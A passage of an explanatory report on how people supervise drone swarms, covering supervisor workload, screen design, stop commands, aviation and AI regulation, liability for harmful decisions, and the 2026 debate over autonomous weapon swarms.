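When there was a delay, people waited to see what each order did, and the swarm stayed better connected. They still found fewer targets than without a delay, so waiting didn't make up for the outdated information. The experiment is only indirect evidence for neglect benevolence, because nobody told participants to wait and the delay also changed what they could see. When they were shown predictions, they did almost as well as without a delay, but 21 people are too few to show that performance was equal. The robots also moved at a constant speed, which made them easier to predict than survey drones that choose their own detours.

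*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* separates two skills a supervisor needs, understanding what the swarm is doing now and predicting how an order will affect it. Suppose a survey drone drops out and two neighbours start moving to cover the gap. A supervisor who sees only the gap sends a third drone, which leaves a new gap. The neighbours of that gap then start moving too.

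The fire service can use simulations and flights to measure how long the swarm normally takes to close a gap. If it takes 90 seconds, the screen can show a 90-second countdown, and the supervisor can usually wait for the countdown to finish before acting. The supervisor should act sooner if the gap is growing, a drone is about to cross a hard limit, or several drones report the same fault.

The procedure for the Melbourne drones had a similar rule. When a drone was out of position, the pilot only had to monitor it and call it back if the distance kept growing. This is sensible for one drone, but nobody can follow 123 distances at once, so the software should calculate whether they are growing across the group.

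### Ways of giving orders

The time an order takes depends on how much of it the supervisor has to specify.

| What the supervisor commands | Example | Useful when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | "Drone 7, go to this point" | One drone has a fault | Moving ten drones at 15 seconds each takes 2.5 minutes |
| A subgroup | "Group B, return" | Each group has its own place or equipment | The supervisor has to remember who is in each group |
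| A goal | "Photograph both sides of this ridge" | Any suitable drone will do | The software may take a drone that is needed elsewhere |
| An area | A shape drawn on the map | The fire is spreading over a wide front | It doesn't say which point to visit first |

The OFFSET commanders could let the software choose the vehicles, name particular vehicles, or address a labelled group. They also loaded plans prepared before the shift and released them one phase at a time. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. Choosing vehicles by name gave more control but took longer and produced the "red lined" episodes. Giving the software a goal saves time only while the supervisor can rely on its choice of drones.

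A person can command a swarm by area, without naming individual drones. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system, also used in OFFSET, in which a person marks areas on a touchscreen and the swarm spreads out to match. The person then follows its progress on plots and marks new areas. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) argues that commanding by area frees people from constantly managing each robot, but leaves testing its effect on their mental load to later work.

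A supervisor can also give any of these orders by voice. "Two drones to the north ridge" is quick to say but may be ambiguous, since there could be two ridges to the north. The software should show its interpretation on the map and wait for the supervisor to confirm it. Spoken orders also compete with other talk. During the longest overload in Adams and colleagues' study, the commander's speech workload was often in the overload range too. A supervisor will probably be on the radio to ground crews when several drones fail, so the most urgent orders also need buttons.

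### What the screen should show

In Melbourne, the screen showed a separate box for each drone with an error, coloured red if the pilot had to act, orange if the drone should return by itself and blue if it only needed monitoring. This works for three drones but not for 400. Warnings that applied to many drones appeared in a pop-up window that the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else. The wind explained most of the errors, but none of these warnings mentioned it.

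A screen for the wildfire survey should start with the group and let the supervisor open the details of any drone. It needs to show four things:

- The state of the group: "17 on plan, two on detours, one out of contact for three minutes."
- Departures from the plan: "Coverage is 81 per cent; the expected range at this point is 88 to 96."
- Reasons for choices: "Drone 7 left its track for a heat source beside unburned ground."
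- Limits about to be reached: "Wind 7 metres per second, limit 8. At this rate, two minutes left."

The software should also group alarms that probably share a cause into one message that a pilot can act on, such as "Forty-five drones out of position, number rising, wind above the limit." Grouping can hide an unrelated fault, like a failing motor on one of those 45 drones, so the software should list any drone that needs a different response on a separate line.

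Reasons help only if they come from the data the software used to make the choice. An explanation composed afterwards may sound convincing but be wrong. The supervisor also needs to know how old the information is. In one OFFSET shift, the commander's display stopped updating just as a group of drones launched. Some of the older models began falling almost at once, but the commander could not start ordering them home until about six minutes after the launch.

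### Specifying the stop command

The Melbourne pilots could stop drones by ordering them to hold position, return, land where they were or shut off their motors. The fire service should decide in advance which of these orders the main stop button sends. For the survey, a suitable rule is that drones drop their current tasks and hold position, or fly to the nearest landing field they can reach if they can't hold. Shutting off the motors makes a drone fall, so it should have a separate control that works on only one drone at a time.

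Under the failsafe rules, the order goes to every drone by default. Drones that receive it should also pass it on, and the ground station should repeat it. In the flocking flights described earlier, nearby drones sometimes received only 40 per cent of messages. At that rate, if the order is sent ten times, there is still an 11 per cent chance that at least one of 20 drones will miss it, even if the losses are independent. Sending it twenty times reduces this to less than 0.1 per cent and takes two seconds at ten messages a second.

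Repeats don't help a drone behind a ridge. Under the survey's failsafe rules, it continues working in its own sector for up to ten minutes before it returns, so the supervisor has to assume it is still flying there. The fire service could instead require drones to receive fresh permission every 60 seconds to continue. They would then stop within a minute of losing contact, but they would have to abandon the survey behind every ridge. The shorter limit makes sense near the village or where helicopters are flying, and the longer one over empty ground.

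Each drone should confirm the order by its number, then report whether it is holding. If the order goes to 20 drones, 19 confirm it and 18 report that they are holding, the screen should mark the other two on its map. For a drone that hasn't replied, the screen should show its last known position and how far it could have flown since. A drone flying at 10 metres per second could be 600 metres away after one minute.

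After a stop order, only a new numbered order from the supervisor should let drones resume work. Otherwise, an old order that arrives late could send a drone back to work. A drone that regains contact should receive the stop order before any other message.

### What ratios regulators allow

US rules for small drones, in force since 2016, allow a person to pilot only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. For the Melbourne show in July 2023, Australia's regulator, CASA, named the pilots who could fly more than one drone at once. Its permission didn't specifically require a second pilot, but the operator's own manual did. The manual also required one ground crew member for every 100 drones, so the crew for 500 drones was two pilots and five ground staff.

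Only one of the two Melbourne pilots had CASA's approval to command a swarm, so the copilot could not take over that role. The operator now requires two approved pilots at every show.

A drone-to-pilot ratio that a regulator has approved for a light show is a poor guide to a survey. Show drones send no requests for detours, and their pilot mostly has to decide whether to launch, continue or stop. Supervising 20 survey drones could therefore be harder than supervising 500 show drones. To interpret an approved ratio, readers need to know what the drones decide, how often they request help and who else is on duty.

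### Whether the supervisor can still change anything

Suppose a supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice a warning, 20 to understand it and 5 to send an order, and the drones take another 5 to respond. The supervisor can then prevent only harm that is more than 40 seconds away. That may be enough time to respond to rising wind, but not to stop two drones that are 1.5 seconds from colliding. The drones have to swerve on their own, and the supervisor isn't usefully overseeing the swerve even if it appears on the screen.

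People still have real control over the swerve because they approved the rule behind it and can ground the drones if it works badly. But they exercise that control before and after the flight, so the fire service shouldn't also count the supervisor as a safeguard during it. A supervisor who is too late for the first failure may still prevent others, for example by calling back drones heading into the same downdraught.

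To find out which faults a supervisor can affect, the fire service can run each simulated fault twice, once with the supervisor's controls working and once with them secretly disconnected. If the results are equally good, the supervisor made no difference. The faults should come without warning, some after an hour of quiet and some during a burst of requests. The supervisor should be someone who did not help build the system.

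A supervisor who stops the drones in time in all 20 trials of a fault could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A supervisor who succeeds with ten drones but not with 20 should supervise ten. If a supervisor can't reliably stop even ten drones in time when a particular fault occurs, the drones need an automatic stop for that fault.

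## Getting approval and assigning responsibility

A fire service that has worked out how many drones one supervisor can handle still needs permission to fly them. Aviation authorities wrote most of their rules for one aircraft with one pilot, so an operator with 20 drones has to find another way to show that it can fly them safely. The same rules affect who is responsible for a harmful decision made by a drone's onboard software.

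### One drone per person

Part 107, the US rules for small drones, sets a limit of one drone per pilot. The limit also applies to visual observers and anyone else at the controls (CustomsMobile, *§ 107.35*). FAA guidance quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft* rules out an exception for automation and makes the remote pilot "directly responsible" for the flight.

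The wildfire survey would need waivers of both this limit and the rule that the pilot must keep the drone in sight. eCFR's *§ 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver* includes both. The FAA publishes examples of safety explanations it has approved. It also wrote a model application for flying four identical drones. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* includes this model, with a warning that it covers only the hazards of its own scenario. An application for the survey would have to explain what happens when 20 drones lose their links, converge on one fire or all return at once.

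Under Part 107, a waiver is also in one person's name, even if that person flies for a company. DRONELIFE (2025) points out that the responsibility and liability fall on that person too.

### The Part 108 proposal

The proposed Part 108 would move most of this responsibility to the company. The final rule was still under review in early December 2026 and may differ from the proposal. Its content was not public when the FAA submitted it in July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

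Operators would need either a permit, for lower-risk flights, or a certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the limits. A permit for aerial surveying would cover up to 25 active drones of up to 110 pounds each, over the three least densely populated of five categories of land. The same limits would apply to "civic interest" flights, which need a government contract. The 20 survey drones would fit within either permit. A larger fleet or a heavier drone would need a certificate, and the operator would have to set up a safety management system and a training programme to get one.

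A permit for 25 drones would not automatically let one person supervise them all. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. It would also have to approve the flight area, and operators would need adequate radio coverage, a procedure for lost links, and launch sites chosen in advance. A wildfire can start far from any approved launch site and burn behind a ridge that could block the radio signal, so the fire service would need to discuss both problems with the FAA before the fire season.

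The proposal creates the jobs of operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinator, who oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate. The fact sheet describes these jobs under certificated operators, while CSIS describes them as a requirement for operators generally, so a permit holder should check whether the final text requires them for permit holders too.

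Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of going through traditional certification. A buyer should ask whether the declaration covers how the drones behave as a group, since tests of one drone can't show this.

DLA Piper (2025) reports industry complaints that the proposal would end new waivers for flying drones out of sight and give companies that already hold them no clear way to move to Part 108. CSIS is more concerned about enforcement, because the proposal offers limited guidance on maintenance standards and the FAA may not have enough inspectors.

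A fire service could also get approval to fly and then be unable to buy the drones. The US communications regulator, the FCC, has proposed banning the import and sale of foreign-made "military-grade" drones. According to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026), that category includes drones that swarm and drones that carry thermal cameras, and the survey drones do both.

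### A European risk assessment, step by step

EU Regulation 2019/947 puts simple flights within the pilot's sight in an "open" category, which requires no prior authorization. The riskiest flights fall into a "certified" category, with rules much like those for crewed aircraft. The survey would fall into the "specific" category between them, in which the operator assesses the risk and the national aviation authority decides whether to authorize the flights.

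The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.5 has ten steps. In the invented survey, each drone is less than a metre across, can't exceed 25 metres per second, and flies over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre.

1. Describe the operation, including the space a drone needs to recover from a fault and the ground where it could fall.
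2. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The survey is in class 3.
3. Lower the class if something reduces the danger, such as a parachute. The survey drones have none.
4. Find the air risk class, from ARC-a (lowest) to ARC-d. Flying low over countryside outside controlled airspace is normally ARC-b.
5. Lower that class if the operator can show that fewer aircraft use the area. A fire attracts helicopters, so the fire service can't.
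6. Plan how to avoid crewed aircraft. For ARC-b, SORA accepts a plan that detects about half of those nearby.
7. Combine the two classes into a level from I to VI, known as the SAIL. Class 3 and ARC-b give level II.
8. Decide how reliably the drones must stay inside their area, given who is outside it.
9. Look up the safety objectives for that level, such as training, maintenance and radio performance.
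10. Assemble the evidence.

Higher levels require stronger evidence. A written declaration is enough for some objectives, but others require test results, and the strictest require an independent check.

Level II could be too low if the survey involves flying over the village. Suppose the village has 800 residents on half a square kilometre, or 1,600 per square kilometre. Flying over it would raise the ground risk to class 5 and the overall level to IV. Each class represents roughly a tenfold change in risk, so the fire service might bring the flight down to class 4 and level III if it could prove that nine in ten residents had left.

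Helicopters are also a problem, because ARC-b assumes the light air traffic of ordinary countryside. If an authority assigned ARC-c because of the fire, even the survey outside the village would be at level IV.

The assessment also shows a problem with the fire service's own limits. A common starting point is a ground buffer as wide as the drone's height, but the drones may fly at 110 metres and only have to stay 100 metres from the village. The fire service should increase that distance or lower the maximum height near the houses.

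### How AI law applies

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves the safety of drones as aircraft to aviation law. Regulators have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write aviation rules, but those requirements don't apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a drone.

The software's purpose can still bring it under the Act, which lists setting priorities for sending out firefighters as a high-risk use. This probably covers software that ranks fires to decide where crews go first, but not software that only maps the fire. If the software is covered, the supplier has to build in logging and human oversight, and the fire service has to keep the logs for at least six months.

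### China's category for swarms

China's interim regulations on drone flights, in force since January 2024, define swarm flight as one system controlling many drones in parallel on the same task through linked data. Operators must apply for permission to fly a swarm, even where a single small drone could fly without applying.

This lets an authority examine the group before it flies. But the definition also requires the drones to fly relatively close together, so it might not cover survey drones 2.2 kilometres apart, even though they share software and can all fail at once.

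### Where the rules fit swarms badly

Limits on each aircraft can fail to account for the risk of flying many together. Under the proposed Part 108 permit, an operator could fly 25 drones of 110 pounds each, or 2,750 pounds in total, but would need a certificate to fly a single 111-pound survey drone. This makes sense if the main danger is one drone falling and hitting something, but less sense if one fault can bring down all 25.

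SORA has a similar weakness because its safety targets are per flight hour. Its model allows about one loss of control per 100 flight hours at level II and one per 10,000 at level IV. Twenty drones accumulate 20 flight hours every hour, so at level II the survey could lose control of a drone every five hours and still meet the target. Losing all 20 at once every 100 hours would give the same average but be much harder for people on the ground to avoid. The fire service should therefore give the authority a separate estimate for shared faults.

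A fleet limit also treats five drones and 25 alike, although a group's behaviour can change abruptly as it grows. An approval for the survey should state the largest number of drones the fire service has tested together and how many may converge on one fire. Drones approved to fly in a fleet of 25 may still get in each other's way when nine of them meet.

Software updates can invalidate that evidence. Updating every drone at once exposes them all to any new fault, but updating a few first means that drones running different versions fly together and may try to avoid each other in incompatible ways. The fire service could test a new version on a few drones flown away from the others, then update the rest before the next survey. It should also ask the authority in advance which changes need a new approval.

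Accident reporting can miss shared faults too. The reporting rule in *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* covers serious injuries and damage to property other than the drone. If an American operator lost 427 drones in a harbour and harmed nothing else, this rule alone would not require a report. The Part 108 proposal would add unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. A broad reading would require a report whenever a survey drone lost contact behind a ridge, so operators need to know whether an expected loss of contact counts.

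### Who answers for a harmful decision

Suppose a survey drone loses track of its position, lands in a field that its software classes as empty, and injures a walker. An aviation authority might penalise whoever broke its rules, while a court decides who compensates the walker. They can hold different parties responsible, because a company that followed every aviation rule may still have sold a defective drone.

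| What investigators find | Who probably answers |
|---|---|
| The fire service marked a field that walkers regularly use | The operator |
| The supervisor received a clear warning in time and ignored it | The operator, and perhaps the supervisor |
| The drone landed much further from its target than the manufacturer declared | The manufacturer |
| An update made the software miss people in shadow | The software supplier, and the operator if it skipped its own tests |

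Several parties may share the blame if something goes wrong. Under Part 107, the remote pilot has final authority over the flight, so the supervisor is the obvious person for the FAA to pursue. Part 108 would give the company primary responsibility. EU rules normally require the operator to name a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, the operator must instead make sure that someone is responsible for each of the pilot's duties.

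In the United States, the walker's claim would mostly depend on state law about negligence and defective products, and a public fire service may have some immunity. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a supplier can be liable for a defect introduced by its update, even if the drone was safe when sold. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective.

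A contract can't take away the walker's rights, but it can settle who reimburses whom. It should also state who may install updates, who tests them and how quickly the supplier must hand over its records.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He reasoned that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen and controlled it, and that neither the maker nor the operator can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour. The machine can't be held responsible either. Swarms seem to make the problem worse, because a harmful movement may come from interactions that nobody wrote into any drone's instructions.

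People can be responsible for a drone's act without having foreseen it, just as employers already pay for harm their employees do at work, often harm they couldn't have predicted. Whoever lets drones leave their tracks by up to 400 metres knows that the drones will sometimes do so for a bad reason, and can decide whether that risk is acceptable. If a drone causes harm within its limits, the people who approved those limits are responsible for the risk they accepted. If it breaks them, investigators look for the fault in the drone or its settings. If the fire service never set a limit for an obvious danger, such as flying over houses, it is responsible for the omission.

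This works well for compensation, as long as the company has enough money or insurance to pay. It works less well for blame, because five people may each have made a small, reasonable choice that contributed to the accident, and the walker can't learn from the company's payment who should have acted differently. People may also blame the supervisor simply for being there, which is unfair if the supervisor needs 40 seconds to intervene and the collision took 1.5 seconds.

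The fire service can narrow the gap by having a named person approve each limit and record the evidence for it. If the 400-metre limit proves dangerous, that person has to explain why it seemed safe, while the company remains liable for the harm. Some accidents will still be nobody's fault morally, as in crewed aviation, but the injured person can be compensated without blaming someone who wasn't at fault.

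### Records of a swarm's decision

Under the Part 108 proposal, operators would record each flight's time, path, purpose, staff and landing place. This shows where a drone went but not why it went there. To reconstruct a decision, investigators also need:

- The limits, maps and failsafes loaded on each drone, and who approved them.
- The version of every program, including any learned model.
- The sensor readings and detector scores that the drone had at the time.
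- Every message the drone received, with the times of sending and arrival.
- The options that the software compared, their scores and the rule that chose between them.
- Each command that the safety filter changed.
- What the supervisor's screen displayed, what the supervisor ordered and which drones confirmed it.
- The wind, the quality of the satellite signals and any warnings from the air commander.

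Investigators need a record of the messages each drone received as well as those it sent. If drones A and B both fly to the north sector, B's record may show that it sent a winning bid, but only A's can show that the bid never arrived. Investigators also need to know how far off each drone's clock was. If A's clock is half a second fast, the record may put A's decision after B's even though A decided first.

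Investigators can test whether the record is complete by running the same software on the recorded data. If the software makes a different choice than it did originally, the record is missing something, perhaps a random number that the software used to break a tie.

Storage space is rarely a problem. If each drone keeps a 200-byte status message from each of the other 19 every second, it stores about 14 megabytes an hour, compared with 9 gigabytes of images. Deciding when to delete the data is harder. The 90 days suggested earlier for position and status records would be too short if the AI Act's six-month minimum applied. Once the images are deleted, nobody can rerun the fire detector on them. After an accident or complaint, the fire service should stop deleting any data from that flight and copy the records to a store that neither the supervisor nor the supplier can edit.

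## Swarms that can use weapons

Nobody can undo a mistaken strike, so armed forces have to settle who makes each decision before the drones take off. Mistakes by a survey drone are easier to remedy, since an insurer can compensate an injured walker and the supervisor can send another drone to survey a missed slope. Some military swarms carry no weapons. Dstl lists intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as the intended tasks for the British Army's eight drones.

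### The decisions in an attack

An attack involves at least seven decisions:

1. Search: which area to look in, and for how long.
2. Detect: whether something is there.
3. Identify: whether it is a tank, an ambulance or a tractor.
4. Choose: which object to attack, and with which drone.
5. Approve: whether the attack is lawful and worth the harm it may do to people nearby.
6. Strike: when to use the weapon.
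7. Abort: whether to call off the strike because something has changed.

A weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself needs a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which the weapon will apply force. The profile is like the numbers a survey drone uses to flag heat sources as "suspicious".

Approval requires more than a match with the profile. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A camera may recognise a tank, but the tank's shape doesn't show how many people are sheltering in the house beside it.

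### What the reported systems delegate

Much of the public information about armed swarms comes from the companies that make them. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted by The Straits Times in 2026, describes several systems, including Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering. Pasika's drones find their own way to an area and circle there until they receive an order to strike targets that the operator has identified. A Ukrainian National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults. This claim comes from a user rather than the manufacturer, but he gave no figures to support it.

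Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, had its first reported success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, claim in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They also claim that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. The total doesn't show how many missions used a swarm or what the software decided on each.

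Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone went further by choosing its own target, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. The test involved only one drone, so it doesn't show how a swarm would divide targets among its members.

| System | What people decide | What the drones decide | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
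| Pasika, Ukraine | The area, the targets and when to strike | The route to the area | Press report and one soldier's opinion |
| Swarmer, Ukraine | The target and whether to attack | How to carry out the attack | Mostly the maker |
| Nemyx, US | The target | Who attacks in what order, and who replaces a lost drone | The maker and a US government video |
| V2U, Russia | Not clear | Whether to take over a target that the drone ahead missed | The Straits Times, naming no source |
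| Swedish test | The map | Which target to strike | Amir |

Launching many drones at once does not prove that they operate as a swarm. Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026, but The Straits Times says only that swarms may have played a role. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because radio networks that let larger groups share data are hard to build.

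Sources also disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality". WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. Outsiders can rarely settle this, because a video of a strike doesn't show who or what picked the target.

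Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks in Geneva, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target. It would therefore probably cover the Swedish drone, despite its human-drawn map, but probably not a Swarmer group whose operator picks every target.

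### When a drone attacks out of turn

Russia's V2U drones reportedly attack in a queue. The first goes for the most important target, the next for the second most important, and so on. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it attacks that target instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind may follow it. The Straits Times describes this as a risk but reports no cases of it.

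Suppose five drones are heading for five targets, and smoke hides drone 2 from drone 3. Drone 3's software treats drone 2 as lost and switches to target 2. Drones 4 and 5 then switch to targets 3 and 4. But drone 2 is still flying normally, so two drones hit target 2 and none hits target 5.

The software has treated something it can't detect as gone, much as a drone that misses a rival's bid calculates that it has won the auction. In the wildfire survey, this mistake produces a duplicate photograph, but in an attack it produces a second explosion, which may hit medics who have come to help or soldiers wounded by the first, whom the law now protects.

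Cancelling a strike could fail in the same way. If a commander sees children near target 2 and orders drone 2 to hold its fire, drone 3 may move up and attack in its place. A cancellation should therefore apply to the target, whichever drone is due to strike it. Drones that lose track of their neighbours should also hold their fire by default. This rule will prevent some strikes the commander wants, and an enemy could exploit it by making the drones lose track of one another, so there will be pressure to relax it.

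### One approval, many strikes

Suppose one commander studies pictures of 20 parked vehicles and approves an attack on all of them. Another approves an attack on "any military truck in this valley before 15:00" and sends 20 drones to look for them. Each has given one approval for up to 20 strikes, but the second commander approved a category and has not seen the trucks that the drones will hit.

Negotiators in Geneva argued over this difference in 2026. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean campaigner's account, reports that they disagreed over whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted the second wording. Pakistan's delegate argued that a profile might otherwise count as a "specific group", so a machine that picks its own targets would fall outside the definition. The article's example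 of such a profile is people in khaki with backpacks and long objects, which also fits farmers carrying tools.

The final text kept "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair said this means a group that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If the system chooses targets from a category, it still counts as an autonomous weapon. The chair's explanation answers much of the objection, though states may give it less weight than the text itself.

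A swarm also repeats mistakes. If a local make of lorry looks like an army truck, every drone running the same software may misidentify it, and all 20 strikes could hit civilians. As with other common-cause failures, a low average error rate would not reveal this risk, and agreement between the drones would not protect against it.

A pause after the first strike could avoid up to 19 of the 20 wrong strikes if it gave someone time to check the result. It would also give the enemy time to scatter, which a simultaneous attack is meant to prevent.

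Jamming makes it harder for anyone to intervene. Suppose a commander approves an attack at 12:00, a jammer cuts the link at 12:02 and the soldiers at the target surrender at 12:05. The approval was lawful when given, but the commander can no longer withdraw it. Fink and Westlake promote swarms as able to keep working when communications fail, and also say that a person makes the final decision. Both can be true only if the person decides before the link fails, and that decision becomes more out of date as time passes. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that there may then be little opportunity to correct poor intelligence.

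### The case for a ban

The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. ICRC (2026) proposes banning those that target people directly and letting the others attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control.

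The best argument against letting swarms choose their own targets is that the law requires a judgement about each attack. The ICRC warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know where a strike will land can't judge whether it will do disproportionate harm to civilians. This argument would hold even if the software recognised tanks better than soldiers do.

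The case for banning attacks on people is even stronger, because whether a soldier is a lawful target can change in seconds. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that autonomous weapons can't recognize the signals that distinguish a fighting soldier from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. A ban on targeting people wouldn't remove the problem completely, because the crew of a targeted tank may also want to surrender.

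### The case for leaving it to commanders

US policy doesn't ban any category of autonomous weapon. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023 (the version cited in Sari's 2026 working paper on target selection). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, but senior officials must review many weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before use.

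The United States (2020) argues that how armed forces use a weapon may matter more than its type, and gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. If the operator picks a tank and fires the missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and find a tank, it could count as autonomous. A ban on the missile would also rule out the first use, in which a person chooses the target.

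The policy's weakness is the word "appropriate". The armed force that wants to use the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate, and outsiders have no fixed standard to check that decision against. A stop button doesn't ensure enough human judgement, because a supervisor who needs 40 seconds to intervene can't stop strikes that are seconds apart. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States included weapons supervised by an operator in its definition of autonomous weapons.

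Supporters of autonomous weapons cite their speed, precision and resistance to jamming. Speed is a strong argument for using them to shoot down incoming missiles, because a person may be too slow and the target is an object. It is a weaker argument for using them to attack ground troops. Pasika reportedly helped stop assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones. It saved time by automating the flight, while its operator still identified the targets.

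Jamming is a better argument for letting drones choose targets. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) says that autonomous weapons could operate where poor or blocked communications might stop traditional systems. A drone that needs last-moment approval can't attack once the enemy jams the link. This argument supports the military usefulness of autonomy, but it doesn't show that the drone will recognise a surrender.

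Precision could save civilians, because a drone that steers until impact may miss less often than an artillery shell. Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that such weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He offered no evidence. Precise steering doesn't help if the software has picked the wrong target. Fink and Westlake themselves call a drone that navigates perfectly and hits the wrong target "an operational failure".

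### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of new rules want "meaningful human control", but a person who presses "approve" every few seconds may have very little. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in 2018. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
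- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Suppose a commander wants a swarm to destroy military trucks, spare ambulances and stop if the soldiers surrender. To satisfy tracking, the swarm's behaviour has to depend on whether a vehicle is a military truck or an ambulance and whether the soldiers have surrendered. A drone that attacks out of turn because smoke hid its neighbour fails to satisfy tracking, since its attack depends on whether it can see the other drone rather than on the commander's reasons for the strike. A swarm that keeps attacking after the soldiers surrender also fails to satisfy it, even if a person approved every target.

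In principle, a swarm could satisfy the tracking condition even with its radio link jammed, if its software reliably recognised ambulances and surrenders and held its fire. If Haines is right about the technology, no current system can do this for surrenders. The condition also doesn't specify whose reasons the swarm must respond to. A swarm might respond perfectly to the reasons of a commander who cares little about civilians, so the law still has to limit the aims a commander may pursue.

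Tracing is difficult in a swarm because knowledge is spread among many people. The engineer who wrote the queueing rule may know that drones can attack out of turn but not that there is a clinic beside target 2, while the commander knows about the clinic but not about the fault. A court might still hold the state or the manufacturer liable, but that would not satisfy tracing, which requires a person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for using it.

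An armed force can narrow this gap by telling commanders about known coordination faults and by refusing to use a swarm whose faults it can't explain to them. It can also limit the number of strikes each approval covers, as well as the area and time. The commander then has to consider how much harm one mistaken approval could do. None of these measures satisfies the tracking condition if the drones can't recognise when they should stop.

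### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one state can block them. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but the CCW has no protocol specifically for them.

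A group of government experts finished three years of work in September 2026. In its report, the group described lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) complains that the US, Russia and other states weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The loss of traceability matters because investigators need a record of how a strike happened to connect it to a responsible person. The chair said the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

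According to OhmyNews, the US and several allies wanted the text to say "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgment and control". Egypt objected that states might then claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. The US wording stayed, but Ireland and Norway secured a sentence saying that people must judge which measures the law requires and carry them out, however they exercise control. For a swarm, such measures could include restricting the area and time of an attack, or ensuring that someone can stop it if civilians appear. Turkey put on record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control at every stage.

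The next decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that this effort failed. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The US had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

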